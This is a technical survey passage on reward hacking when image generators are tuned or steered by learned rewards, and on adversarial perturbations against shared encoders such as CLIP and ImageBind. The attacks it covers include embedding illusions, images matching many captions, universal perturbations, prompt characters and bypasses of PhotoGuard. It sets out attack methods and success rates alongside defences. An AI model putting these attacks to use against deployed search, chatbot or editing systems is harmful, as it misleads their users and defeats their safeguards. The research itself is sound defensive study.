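Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack that the generator carries out on the reward model. Their hypothesis is that a reward model's score agrees with human preference where it changes slowly as the image changes, and departs from it where the score is steep. They measure steepness, which they call sharpness, as the average drop from an image's score to the lowest score nearby:

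$$S = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ r(x) - \min_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \Big]$$

Finding the true minimum requires too much computation, so the method takes one step of length $\rho$ against the reward's gradient and uses the score there. This is a one-step attack with a Euclidean budget. For small $\rho$, the drop in score is about $\rho\, \lVert \nabla_x r(x) \rVert$, so $S$ is roughly $\rho$ times the average length of the reward's input gradient.

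To test the hypothesis, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximise HPSv2, using DRaFT on the last sampling step. During training they tracked the sharpness of HPSv2 and the images' PickScore and ImageReward scores. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so images tended to score worse on both when HPSv2 was steeper.

The correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. They come from one generator, one reward and one fine-tuning method, and two measurements taken during a single training run may correlate simply because both change as training goes on. For example, if sharpness rises with every update while image quality falls for another reason, the two will still be correlated.

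The independent scores are also reward models. PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP model like HPSv2, so images that exploit one may exploit the other, and both may overlook the same defects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images in which people had judged one image free of visible defects and the other defective, for example because of a distorted object. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half. The test did not include PickScore.

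#### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim's remedy is to train the generator on the lowest score in the neighbourhood of each image, $\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} r(x + \delta)$, which they call the flattened reward. This resembles randomised smoothing, but it uses the lowest nearby score instead of the average, and the reward model needs no retraining.

1. The generator makes an image.
2. The program shifts the image by a distance $\rho$ in the direction that lowers its score fastest.
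3. It also shifts the generator's weights by a small distance, again in the direction that lowers the score.
4. It computes the gradient of the reward for the shifted image and weights, and uses this gradient to update the original weights.

Suppose the reward has a narrow spike on the side of a broad hill. The ordinary gradient on the flank of the spike points to its tip. After the shift, the image lies off the spike, and the gradient there points up the hill. For small shifts, the new gradient is approximately

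$$\nabla_x r\Big( x - \rho\, \frac{\nabla_x r}{\lVert \nabla_x r \rVert} \Big) \approx \nabla_x \Big( r(x) - \rho\, \lVert \nabla_x r(x) \rVert \Big)$$

so the method subtracts a penalty for steepness. Like averaging over noise, it changes nothing if the reward is linear, because the steepness is then the same everywhere.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with HPSv2 as the training reward, the average scores on a set of test prompts were as follows.

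| Fine-tuning | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT, flattened reward | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary AlignProp raised the training reward but lowered PickScore, a mild sign of reward hacking, though ImageReward rose. With the flattened reward, all three scores improved. Flattening also helped on larger generators, but much less. On Stable Diffusion 3, for example, ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and flattening raised it to 22.41.

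The results don't show that flattening worked by blocking false gains. A method that only removed false reward should leave the training score unchanged or lower it, but AlignProp's gain on that score grew from 1.36 to 8.45. Flattening therefore seems to have made training more effective, and the better scores on the other models may come more from faster progress than from reduced reward hacking. Shifting only the weights raised AlignProp's ImageReward to 0.511, compared with 0.453 for shifting only the image. The image shift is also tiny, with a best $\rho$ of 0.01. If that length covers all 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 image, each value moves by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. Ganz and Elad's adversarial training of CLIP, by comparison, used a length of 1.5.

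Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images made with and without their method. They describe the results as supporting evidence, but say the group was too small for firm conclusions.

### The case for a biased sampler

In steering, the sampler must estimate an average over many possible pictures, and Dandapanthula and Boffi trace reward hacking to errors in that estimate. Their main evidence is a case where exact steering has a formula, with normally distributed data and a reward equal to minus the squared distance to a target point $a$.

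Along a single direction, let the data have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. Exact steering at scale $w$ should draw samples from

$$\tilde p(x) \propto \exp\Big( -\frac{(x - \mu)^2}{2v} - w\,(x - a)^2 \Big)$$

This is also a normal distribution. Adding the coefficients of $x^2$ gives a variance of $v / (1 + 2wv)$, and the mean is a fraction $2wv/(1 + 2wv)$ of the way from $\mu$ to $a$.

To get there, the sampler needs the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{w\, r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$ at every step. This gradient is an average of the reward's gradients at all the clean pictures that $x_t$ could still become, weighted by $e^{w\, r(x_0)}$. Pictures near the target get the most weight, and at those pictures the reward has a small gradient, so the exact push is gentle. Practical methods often draw a single possible picture and use its gradient. With only one picture there is nothing to weight it against,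 and the push is too strong. If $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the clean pictures still possible, the two pushes are

$$\underbrace{-\frac{2w\,(m - a)}{1 + 2w s^2}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_t}}_{\text{exact}} \qquad \underbrace{-2w\,(m - a)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_t}}_{\text{one sample, on average}}$$

At the start of sampling, nothing about the picture is determined yet, so $s^2 = v$. If $wv = 2$, the one-sample push is then five times too strong. The excess shrinks to zero as the noise disappears. Training-free guidance makes the same error in this example, because its clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$ is the mean $m$, and differentiating $w\, r(\hat x_0)$ gives the expression on the right.

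Adding up the one-sample pushes over the whole of sampling, Dandapanthula and Boffi found that the mean covers a share

$$\sqrt{\pi w v}\; e^{-wv}\, \mathrm{erfi}\big( \sqrt{wv} \big), \qquad \mathrm{erfi}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \int_0^z e^{t^2} dt$$

of the distance to the target, and that a share $e^{-2wv}$ of the variance remains. For $wv = 2$, the first formula gives $2.507 \times 0.1353 \times 3.773 \approx 1.28$ and the second gives $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$.

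| $wv$ | Distance covered, exact | Distance covered, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 1.8% |

When the data have mean 0 and variance 1 and the reward is highest at 10, exact steering produces samples with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.45. One-sample steering produces samples with a mean of 12.8 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so they are nearly identical and overshoot the point of highest reward.

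In that example, the overshoot gives a lower average reward than exact steering, −7.9 against −4.2. One-sample steering gives a higher average reward only when the target lies within about 2.2 standard deviations of the data's mean. The Gaussian case therefore shows excessive steering and lost variety, which Dandapanthula and Boffi count as reward hacking because the samples no longer follow the intended distribution. It doesn't show a score rising while the pictures get worse in ways the score doesn't measure, because the reward is the whole objective here.

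The figures also assume a noise schedule under which the finished picture does not depend on the starting noise. Guidance is weaker under other schedules, which offsets part of the error.

#### Damping

The remedy follows from comparing the two pushes. Dividing the guidance scale by the excess factor gives

$$w_t = \frac{w}{1 + 2w s_t^2}, \qquad s_t^2 = \frac{v\, \sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t v + \sigma_t^2}$$

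where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mixture of image and noise at time $t$. For $v = 1$ and $w = 2$, the scale starts at 0.4, reaches 0.67 when $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and 1.43 when $\alpha_t = 0.9$, and ends at 2. Damping costs no extra computation. It is exact when the data are normal with the same variance in every direction. Image data are not, so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat $v$ as a setting to tune.

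They tried damping on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image generator, with two hand-written rewards as well as ImageReward. One of the hand-written rewards measured how blue the image was, and undamped steering washed the orange out of a fox's fur. The other measured how much brighter a circle in the top right corner was than the rest of the image, and undamped steering removed a welder from the scene to brighten the circle. Damped steering kept the orange fur and the welder while still raising the reward.

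These examples do not clearly support the theory. Both hand-written rewards are linear in the pixel values, and for a linear reward and normally distributed data, the one-sample push is exact on average. A bias may still arise because real images aren't normally distributed and FLUX.1 works on compressed images, but the Gaussian formulas do not establish it. The experiments also rescaled every guidance gradient to the same length, used four images per setting, and tuned $v$ separately for different prompts. Damping could have helped simply by weakening the guidance early in sampling, when the picture's contents are determined.

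In another FLUX.1 test, the reward came from a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. It estimated the probability that a diner's neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". Undamped steering lowered the average from 0.78 to 0.63, while damped steering raised it to 0.83. Here too, undamped steering lowered the reward it was meant to raise, which is poor optimisation, not reward hacking as Hong and colleagues use the term.

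One-sample steering can also fail to favor a better kind of picture. Suppose half of a generator's pictures are of one kind and half of another, and the reward subtracts a fixed penalty $R$ from every picture of the second kind. The reward is constant within each kind, so its gradient is zero, steering has no effect, and half the samples are still of the second kind. Exact steering would produce the first kind with probability $1/(1 + e^{-wR})$. Making $n$ pictures and keeping the one with the highest reward produces the first kind with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, or 94% for $n = 4$, and Dandapanthula and Boffi measured 93.1%.

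### Hacking by reinforcement learning

Both explanations concern methods that use the reward's gradient. Many developers now fine-tune generators by reinforcement learning, which uses only the reward's value. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on one such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), since mid-2025. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of $G$ images, and the program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

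$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four images score 20, 21, 22 and 25, their values of $\hat A$ are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then makes the random choices that led to the last image more probable and those that led to the first two less probable. This requires differentiating the generator's probabilities but not the reward, so the reward can be a rule or an object detector. Some variants do use the reward's gradient; Euphonium, for example, adds it to the sampling steps during training.

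Flow-GRPO is the standard reinforcement learning method for image generators, and it needs no reward gradient. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore, which rose from 21.70 to 22.82. The paper also used it to train the generator on a program that reads the text in an image, and text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Twelve expert judges then compared images from the trained and untrained generators. They found that PickScore training had lowered image quality and that text training had lowered both quality and aesthetic appeal. This is better evidence of hacking than a disagreement between two reward models, because it relies on human judgment.

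Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images piece by piece instead of removing noise, on several rewards in turn. HPSv2 pushed it towards vivid, oversaturated colours, while an object detector pushed it towards simple scenes centred on one object. Every reward they tried, including HPSv2 and the detector together, left malformed objects such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They had another AI model, GPT-4o, rate images from the larger version of Janus-Pro:

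| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HPSv2 and a defect detector | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The defect detector is a vision-language model whose prompt the researchers tuned on about 200 labelled images. Training the smaller version of Janus-Pro with HPSv2 raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, so whether realism falls depends on the generator as well as the reward.

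*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that hacking is typically worse with rule-based rewards than with human-preference rewards. A generator trained on GenEval alone produced the requested objects but often left out the background. Penalising the generator for moving away from its original version slowed the rise in reward, but at the same reward level the pictures showed similar faults with and without the penalty. Adding HPSv2 as a second reward delayed the faults, but they still appeared after long enough training. Liang and colleagues judged the faults by eye.

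These studies show that reward hacking doesn't require the reward's gradient or the one-sample estimate of it. They don't rule out a broader adversarial explanation, because attackers can also find adversarial examples by trial and error, as Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search did using only a classifier's confidence. But most of the reported faults are visible and easy to name, such as garish colours, missing backgrounds and extra limbs. They look more like the results of a reward that gives credit for the wrong things, or too few things, than like hidden patterns that only the reward model can detect.

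The reward model's gradient could still make reward hacking worse. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 hypothesis that methods with direct access to the gradient are more prone to reward hacking, but none of these studies compares training with and without the gradient at equal reward.

Mao and colleagues' remedy suggests that the reward model's errors themselves matter. They retrained the reward model whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than a set of high-quality reference images, so that the reference images would score higher. This resembles adversarial training, with the generator's images as the attacks. PickScore ended at 22.78, almost the same as with Flow-GRPO, but the judges preferred the new images for quality 70% of the time. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the gain may come partly from what the reward model learned from those images,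 and not only from fixing its errors.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Flattening and damping cannot replace each other. With the quadratic reward, flattening makes the overshoot slightly worse. At a distance $d$ from the target, the reward's gradient has length $2d$. Flattening takes the gradient at a point $\rho$ further away, which increases its length to $2(d + \rho)$ and strengthens the push. Damping does not remove a false spike in the reward, so the spike remains part of the distribution that exact steering aims at.

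A decisive test would steer one generator with one learned reward model in four ways, combining the ordinary or flattened reward with an ordinary or corrected estimate of the average. For a fifth set of images, researchers would use no reward gradient. They would draw 1,000 unguided images for each prompt and select among them at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{w\, r(x)}$, which approximates exact steering without the disputed shortcuts. They would adjust $w$ until all five sets had the same average reward, because weaker steering produces fewer faults whatever their cause. People who did not know which set an image came from would then judge its quality and fit to the prompt.

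If Kim and Sim are right, flattening should make the steered images nearly as good as the selected ones, even with the uncorrected estimate. If Dandapanthula and Boffi are right, correcting the estimate should do the same, even with the ordinary reward. If people find the selected images just as faulty as the steered ones, the problem is that the reward model gives faulty images high scores, which neither remedy addresses.

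Selection can test only moderate increases in reward. If rewards are normally distributed for each prompt, raising the average by two standard deviations leaves the equivalent of about 18 independent images out of every 1,000, and raising it by three leaves less than one. Testing larger increases would require a sampler whose correct output is already known, as in the Gaussian case, or many more images per prompt.

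## Perturbed inputs to systems built on a pretrained encoder

Guidance and fine-tuning can go wrong by accident. But the encoders in many guides are also used in systems that accept pictures and text from strangers, such as image search engines, chatbots that describe photographs, and image generators. Someone may alter these inputs on purpose. Training an encoder is expensive, so many developers download a public one and train only a small model on top of it. An attacker can download the same encoder and compute its input gradient.

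### From one encoder to many systems

Let $f$ be the public encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a vector called its embedding. Let $h$ be the developer's own model, which turns the embedding into a class, a description or a new picture, so that the system's answer is $h(f(x))$. The attacker chooses a target vector $v$ and looks for a small change that turns the embedding towards it:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; 1 - \cos\big( f(x + \delta),\, v \big)$$

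Projected gradient descent solves this in the same way it solves an attack on a classifier. Encoders like CLIP place images and text in one space, so $v$ can be the embedding of a sentence, and the attacker doesn't need an image of the target. The formula does not contain $h$, so one altered image can mislead systems the attacker has never seen.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageBind, an encoder that maps images, text, sound and thermal images into one space. They paired 100 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen captions and altered each photograph so that its embedding would match that of its assigned caption. A photograph and its correct caption had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, but photographs altered within a perturbation budget of 16/255 reached 0.96 with the wrong caption. Since unit vectors with cosine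 similarity $s$ lie $\sqrt{2 - 2s}$ apart, the altered photographs were about 0.3 from the wrong caption, while ordinary photographs were about 1.2 from the right one.

Keeping $h$ secret does not protect the developer if the system computes embeddings with the attacker's encoder or a closely related one, any fine-tuning has left that encoder mostly unchanged, and the system's output depends on the picture only through its embedding.

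Under these conditions the error passes on almost by definition. If the altered image had exactly the embedding $v$, then $h$ would receive the same numbers as for a genuine input with that embedding. When the match is only close, the result depends on how sharply $h$ reacts. For a linear model with weights $w$,

$$\big| w \cdot f(x + \delta) - w \cdot v \big| \le \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert f(x + \delta) - v \rVert$$

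The same inequality can help the developer. With $f(x)$ in place of $v$, it implies that if small pixel changes barely move the embedding, they barely move the output of a linear model with moderate weights. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves two bounds of this kind. These bounds do not show that a fragile encoder makes every system fragile, because $h$ may ignore the directions in which the attack moves the embedding. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves a weaker result. In a simplified model of the data, an encoder can minimise the ordinary pretraining loss and still leave a classifier built on it open to attack.

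#### The same encoder, or a relative

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely two encoders must be related for an altered image made against one to fool the other. They made altered images against OpenCLIP, a family of open reproductions of CLIP, and counted how often other encoders, including ImageBind and AudioCLIP, put them in the attacker's class. ImageBind extends a vision-transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP, which adds sound, extends a ResNet-50 version.

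| Encoder used for the attack | Success on ImageBind | Success on AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 100% | 1% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0% | 88% |
| Both at once | 100% | 90% |

Adversarial inputs almost always transferred within an architecture but rarely between the two. Inputs optimized against both encoders at once worked on both architectures, so an attacker who does not know which version a system uses can target several at once.

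When no related encoder is available, the attacker can query the system instead. Zhang and colleagues did this with Amazon's Titan encoder, whose weights are private. They started from images perturbed using other encoders, changed them by trial and error, and got 42% of them classified as the target class. Each image took about 18,000 queries and cost about a dollar.

#### Little change in fine-tuning

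The AudioCLIP column in the table is for a partly trained version that its developers had released for compatibility with CLIP. The altered images did not transfer to the fully fine-tuned version, which had merged the spaces for sound, images and text. Enough fine-tuning can therefore prevent transfer.

How much fine-tuning is enough to stop an attack probably depends on the attack and on what the developer retrains. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it produces a chosen answer on unknown tasks and still works after fine-tuning. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) extends the argument to encoders for EEG recordings of brain activity.

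#### No check outside the embedding

A developer can also process the picture before encoding it. When Zhang and colleagues added JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. They then built an approximation of JPEG into the attack, and its success rate against the systems with compression rose to 88% and 94%, respectively.

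A similar method compares an image's embeddings before and after a harmless change, such as a flip or a slight blur. Unperturbed photographs had an average similarity of 0.88 to their changed copies, compared with 0.37 for perturbed ones. Perturbed images made to survive JPEG compression averaged 0.78, and their scores overlapped with those of unperturbed photographs.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) pass the input through a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture and redraws it. They sample several redrawn versions and combine the answers. On ImageBind this cut the attack's success to near zero. Given the JPEG results, it is worth also measuring the attack's success when the attacker includes the redrawing step in the search.

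### Fooling CLIP as a classifier

In January 2021, a week after OpenAI presented CLIP, Fort published an attack on it in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.37%. Fort perturbed images by following the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong class name, and CLIP usually gave that name over 90% of the probability after fewer than 100 steps.

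The small temperature in CLIP's softmax helps explain why this is easy. At the minimum temperature of 0.01, a caption gets 90% of the probability if its similarity to the image is just 0.044 higher than that of each of nine other captions, since $e^{4.4}$ is about 81 and $81/(81 + 9) = 0.9$. The attacker only has to make the image match the false caption slightly better than it matches the others, even if the match is poor.

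Fort then tested the altered images with new captions. An aeroplane image altered to match "frog" also matched "toad" when the list used different names for the same classes. Another, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". The effect was much weaker with such vague descriptions, and Fort gives examples of it but no success rates.

Fort took this as support for the view that the altered image looks to CLIP like the broad concept of a frog, and does not depend on a quirk of one word. Geometry partly explains this result. The angle between the image and "toad" can't exceed the angle between the image and "frog" plus the angle between the two words. If the image's similarity to "frog" is 0.96 and the words' similarity to each other is 0.9, the image's similarity to "toad" must be at least 0.74. If the image's similarity to "frog" is only 0.3,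 the bound is too weak to be useful, and an experiment is needed to tell whether the error carries over to "toad".

### One image for many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that CLIP would match with many unrelated captions. Given captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$, they maximised the lowest of the similarities,

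$$\max_x\; \min_{k}\; \cos\big( f(x),\, g(c_k) \big)$$

where $g$ is the text encoder. An average would have allowed an image that fits a few captions very well and the rest badly.

The first test used the titles of ten famous artworks. Each real artwork had a similarity of 0.27 to 0.33 with its own title. One image, found by 1,000 gradient steps from a random start, reached 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. CLIP would therefore rank this image above the *Mona Lisa* for "Mona Lisa" and above *Guernica* for "Guernica".

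The explanation that Freiberger and colleagues offer is the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP's image vectors and text vectors to occupy separate regions of the shared space. A real photograph rarely gets much above 0.3 with a fitting caption, which leaves room above it. A short calculation shows how much. Suppose $n$ caption vectors all have similarity $\rho$ with one another. The vector pointing along their average has the similarity

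$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n - 1)\,\rho}{n}}$$

with each of them. For 25 captions and $\rho = 0.1$, which would make them almost unrelated, this is 0.37. At $\rho = 0.7$ it is 0.84. One point in the space can therefore fit all 25 captions better than real pictures fit their own, and the search only has to find an image that the encoder sends near it.

In the larger test, Freiberger and colleagues measured the share of real photographs from 25 ImageNet classes that scored lower than the fooling image on their own class's caption. One search started from a photograph and could change each pixel value by up to 15 brightness steps, more than attacks usually allow. Limits of 10 steps or less gave poor results. Another search used no gradients and adjusted the code that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into an image.

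| Search | Real photographs outscored, 25 target classes | Other 975 classes | Target classes, after closing part of the gap | The same, with a new attack on the corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps from a random image | 99.92% | 87.3% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Gradient steps from a photograph | 99.76% | 88.63% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Evolutionary search, no gradients | 97.92% | 74.02% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

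The third column shows that the images also scored well on classes they were not made for. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to the classes' related meanings. An image they made for half of the words under a general term, such as breeds under "dog", scored nearly as high on the other half.

One partial defence is to narrow the gap between image and text vectors by moving all vectors of each kind a quarter of the way towards the other kind's average. Existing fooling images failed against the corrected model, but new ones made against it still outscored between 39% and 63% of the photographs. A separate network recognised fooling images with 99.01% accuracy, but it was trained and tested on images from one kind of search against one CLIP model.

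Images that score highly with every caption matter more for search than for classification. A classifier compares captions for one image, so such an image gives it no clear answer. In search, where images are compared for one caption, a single planted picture could come first for a wide range of queries. BLIP and SigLIP were also vulnerable.

### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern $\delta$ that misleads a model when an attacker adds it to almost any image. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, designed one to work on CLIP encoders that the attacker does not have. It minimises the similarity between each image's embedding before and after the change, averaged over many images and many public encoders:

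$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 12/255}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\big( f_i(x + \delta),\, f_i(x) \big)$$

Computing gradients for 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so the program picks a few each time, favouring those it has seldom tried and those that the current pattern fools least. Huang and colleagues then added the finished pattern to the images of eight data sets and tested nine CLIP encoders that were not used in the search. They report the relative loss of performance, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The last two columns show results for image captioning by two models that combine an image encoder with a language model.

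| Encoders available to the search | Zero-shot classification, average | ImageNet | Captions, BLIP-2 | Captions, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in each column | 51.6% | 40.4% | 13.0% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 18.9% | 9.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 44.8% | 21.0% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 52.9% | 24.2% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 29.6% |

Most of the gain comes from having many encoders. With 16 available, choosing among them at random gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the full selection rule. The pattern therefore seems to exploit something that CLIP encoders share, as expected if non-robust features cause transfer. On its own, the pattern looks like buildings mixed with bits of meaningless text, but the encoders associate it with very different things, such as cheese.

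The results on models with a language component vary widely. The loss was 64.1% for BLIP-2's captions but 4.0% for MiniGPT-4 on questions that blind people asked about their photographs. These models contain fine-tuned encoders or extra layers between the encoder and the language model, and Huang and colleagues' search included none of their encoders. The attack in the table also makes answers wrong without aiming for a particular answer, which is easier than what Zhang and colleagues did.

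### A defence that changes the encoder

Adversarial training can make the encoder itself harder to fool, as it did for CLIPAG, but it usually costs accuracy on ordinary images. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, cite an earlier method that raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% while lowering clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. Their own method, ZePAD, uses three encoders:

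- two public encoders, pretrained by different methods, which the developer fine-tunes on attacked images;
- a third encoder, which the developer trains on clean images only.

Each encoder has its own classifier. If $m$ is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class, its vote has a weight proportional to $m\, e^{3(m - 0.5)}$, so a classifier with $m = 0.9$ counts about six times as much as one with $m = 0.5$. The idea is that the classifier on the encoder trained on clean images will be confident on clean images, and the other two will be confident on attacked ones.

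Lei and colleagues tested 11 encoders, all with the small ResNet-18 architecture and none of them CLIP. The attacker made a universal perturbation with a budget of 10/255 and did not know the final task. The reported averages are for the encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

| Final task | Clean, undefended | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.72% | 93.18% | 14.89% | 73.37% |
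| Traffic signs | 70.10% | 94.33% | 14.22% | 70.09% |
| House numbers | 65.15% | 94.35% | 12.79% | 85.84% |

The rise in clean accuracy comes largely from the third encoder, which was trained on images from the final task. In a test on animal photographs, clean accuracy was 85.01% for the undefended system, 91.66% with all three encoders and 84.51% without the third.

In the same test, combining the three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.46% to 59.40%, and fine-tuning raised it to 74.71%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from no longer relying only on the encoder the attacker had access to. An attacker who knows about all three could target them together, as Zhang and colleagues did with two versions of CLIP, so the figures in the table probably overstate the protection against such an attacker.

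ZePAD is also meant to need tuning only once for many tasks, and the results partly support this. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images of house numbers averaged 13.11% without a defence, 59.47% with ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10, and 86.97% with ZePAD tuned on house numbers.

### Generators that read embeddings

The error also affects generators that make pictures from embeddings. Zhang and colleagues gave their altered photographs to BindDiffusion, which turns ImageBind embeddings into pictures, and had a separate classifier label the results. The classifier assigned the right class to 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photographs. When the photographs were altered, it assigned the photograph's class to none of the generated pictures and the attacker's class to 64%. The attacker's class was among its top five guesses for 92% of these pictures.

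They also steered thermal images towards the text "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT, a chatbot that reads ImageBind embeddings, what the images showed. About two thirds of its answers described something unsafe, compared with none for the original images.

An altered image must match the target caption more closely to fool a generator than to fool a classifier. In one experiment without gradients, altered images with a similarity of 0.26 to the caption had 98% success in zero-shot classification, but no generated picture showed the target class. At a similarity of 0.37, 38% of the generated pictures did. An attack on a shared encoder can therefore do very different amounts of damage to the systems that use it.

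#### Five characters in a prompt

Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) searched for the five added characters that would most reduce the similarity between a prompt's original and changed embeddings. The search used only the text encoder and generated no images.

For 20 prompts with ten images each, the CLIP similarity between the images and the original prompt was 0.277 without the attack. Adding five random characters lowered it only slightly, to 0.271, while characters found by an evolutionary algorithm lowered it to 0.203. In one example, a prompt about a bicycle against a brick wall produced pictures of something like a film robot.

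In Freiberger and colleagues' test with a similar CLIP model, famous artworks had similarities of 0.03 to 0.20 with each other's titles. The average of 0.203 is just above that range, so the pictures had not necessarily lost all connection with the prompt. The average is also rough, because it comes from only 20 prompts.

Zhuang and colleagues could also remove one object from the generated images. They compared embeddings of sentences with and without the phrase "and a young man", found the dimensions that changed consistently, and searched for characters that affected only those. Similarity between the images and the unwanted content fell from 0.229 to 0.186, a smaller drop than in the untargeted attack.

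### Perturbations that protect pictures

A perturbation can also protect the person who adds it. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, in which someone perturbs a photograph before posting it so that an image editor will fail to produce a convincing fake from it.

The encoder here is not CLIP. Stable Diffusion compresses each picture into a smaller code with its own encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and does its editing on the code. PhotoGuard's simpler version moves the photograph's code towards that of a plain grey image:

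$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 16/255} \big\lVert \mathcal{E}(x + \delta) - \mathcal{E}(x_{\text{grey}}) \big\rVert^2$$

The editor then starts from something like a grey square, but it still follows the prompt. When Salman and colleagues asked it to turn a photograph of two men at a tennis match into one of a wedding, it produced wedding suits with visible faults. A stronger version of the attack replaces $\mathcal{E}$ with the whole editing process, so that the final picture comes out grey or random. This requires gradients through the denoising steps, and Salman and colleagues could compute them through only a few.

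They made 60 edits of protected and unprotected pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the two sets. Identical pictures have a structural similarity index of 1.

| Added to the photograph | FID between the two sets of edits | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 82.57 | 0.75 |
| Attack on the encoder | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Attack on the whole process | 167.6 | 0.50 |

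These numbers measure how much the edits changed, but a changed edit can still be a convincing fake. FID is unreliable for 60 images, as the 82.57 for harmless noise suggests. Salman and colleagues also first searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected photograph, then reused it on the protected one. Someone making a fake would search for a seed that works on the protected photograph, which is a harder test of the protection.

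Salman and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in their method. Cropping, rotating or filtering the picture may remove the perturbation's effect, and a perturbation made for one model may not work on its successors. They proposed that developers train future models to respond to existing perturbations, which would need the cooperation of the companies that make the editors.

The first weakness appeared within months, when *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reported that saving a protected picture at a JPEG quality between 95% and 85% removed enough of PhotoGuard's encoder perturbation to allow stable edits. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) broke protections in a setting closer to real use, where the protector optimises against one model and the editor cleans the picture and edits it with a different one. *BlurGuard* (2025) proposed a sturdier protection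 after finding existing ones vulnerable, but noted that no perturbation helps once an unprotected copy is public.

Commercial editors are even harder to protect against. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that earlier methods usually need to know the editor's weights and the prompt in advance, and companies do not publish the weights of editors such as GPT-Image. Content filters built on pretrained models are also vulnerable to altered inputs.

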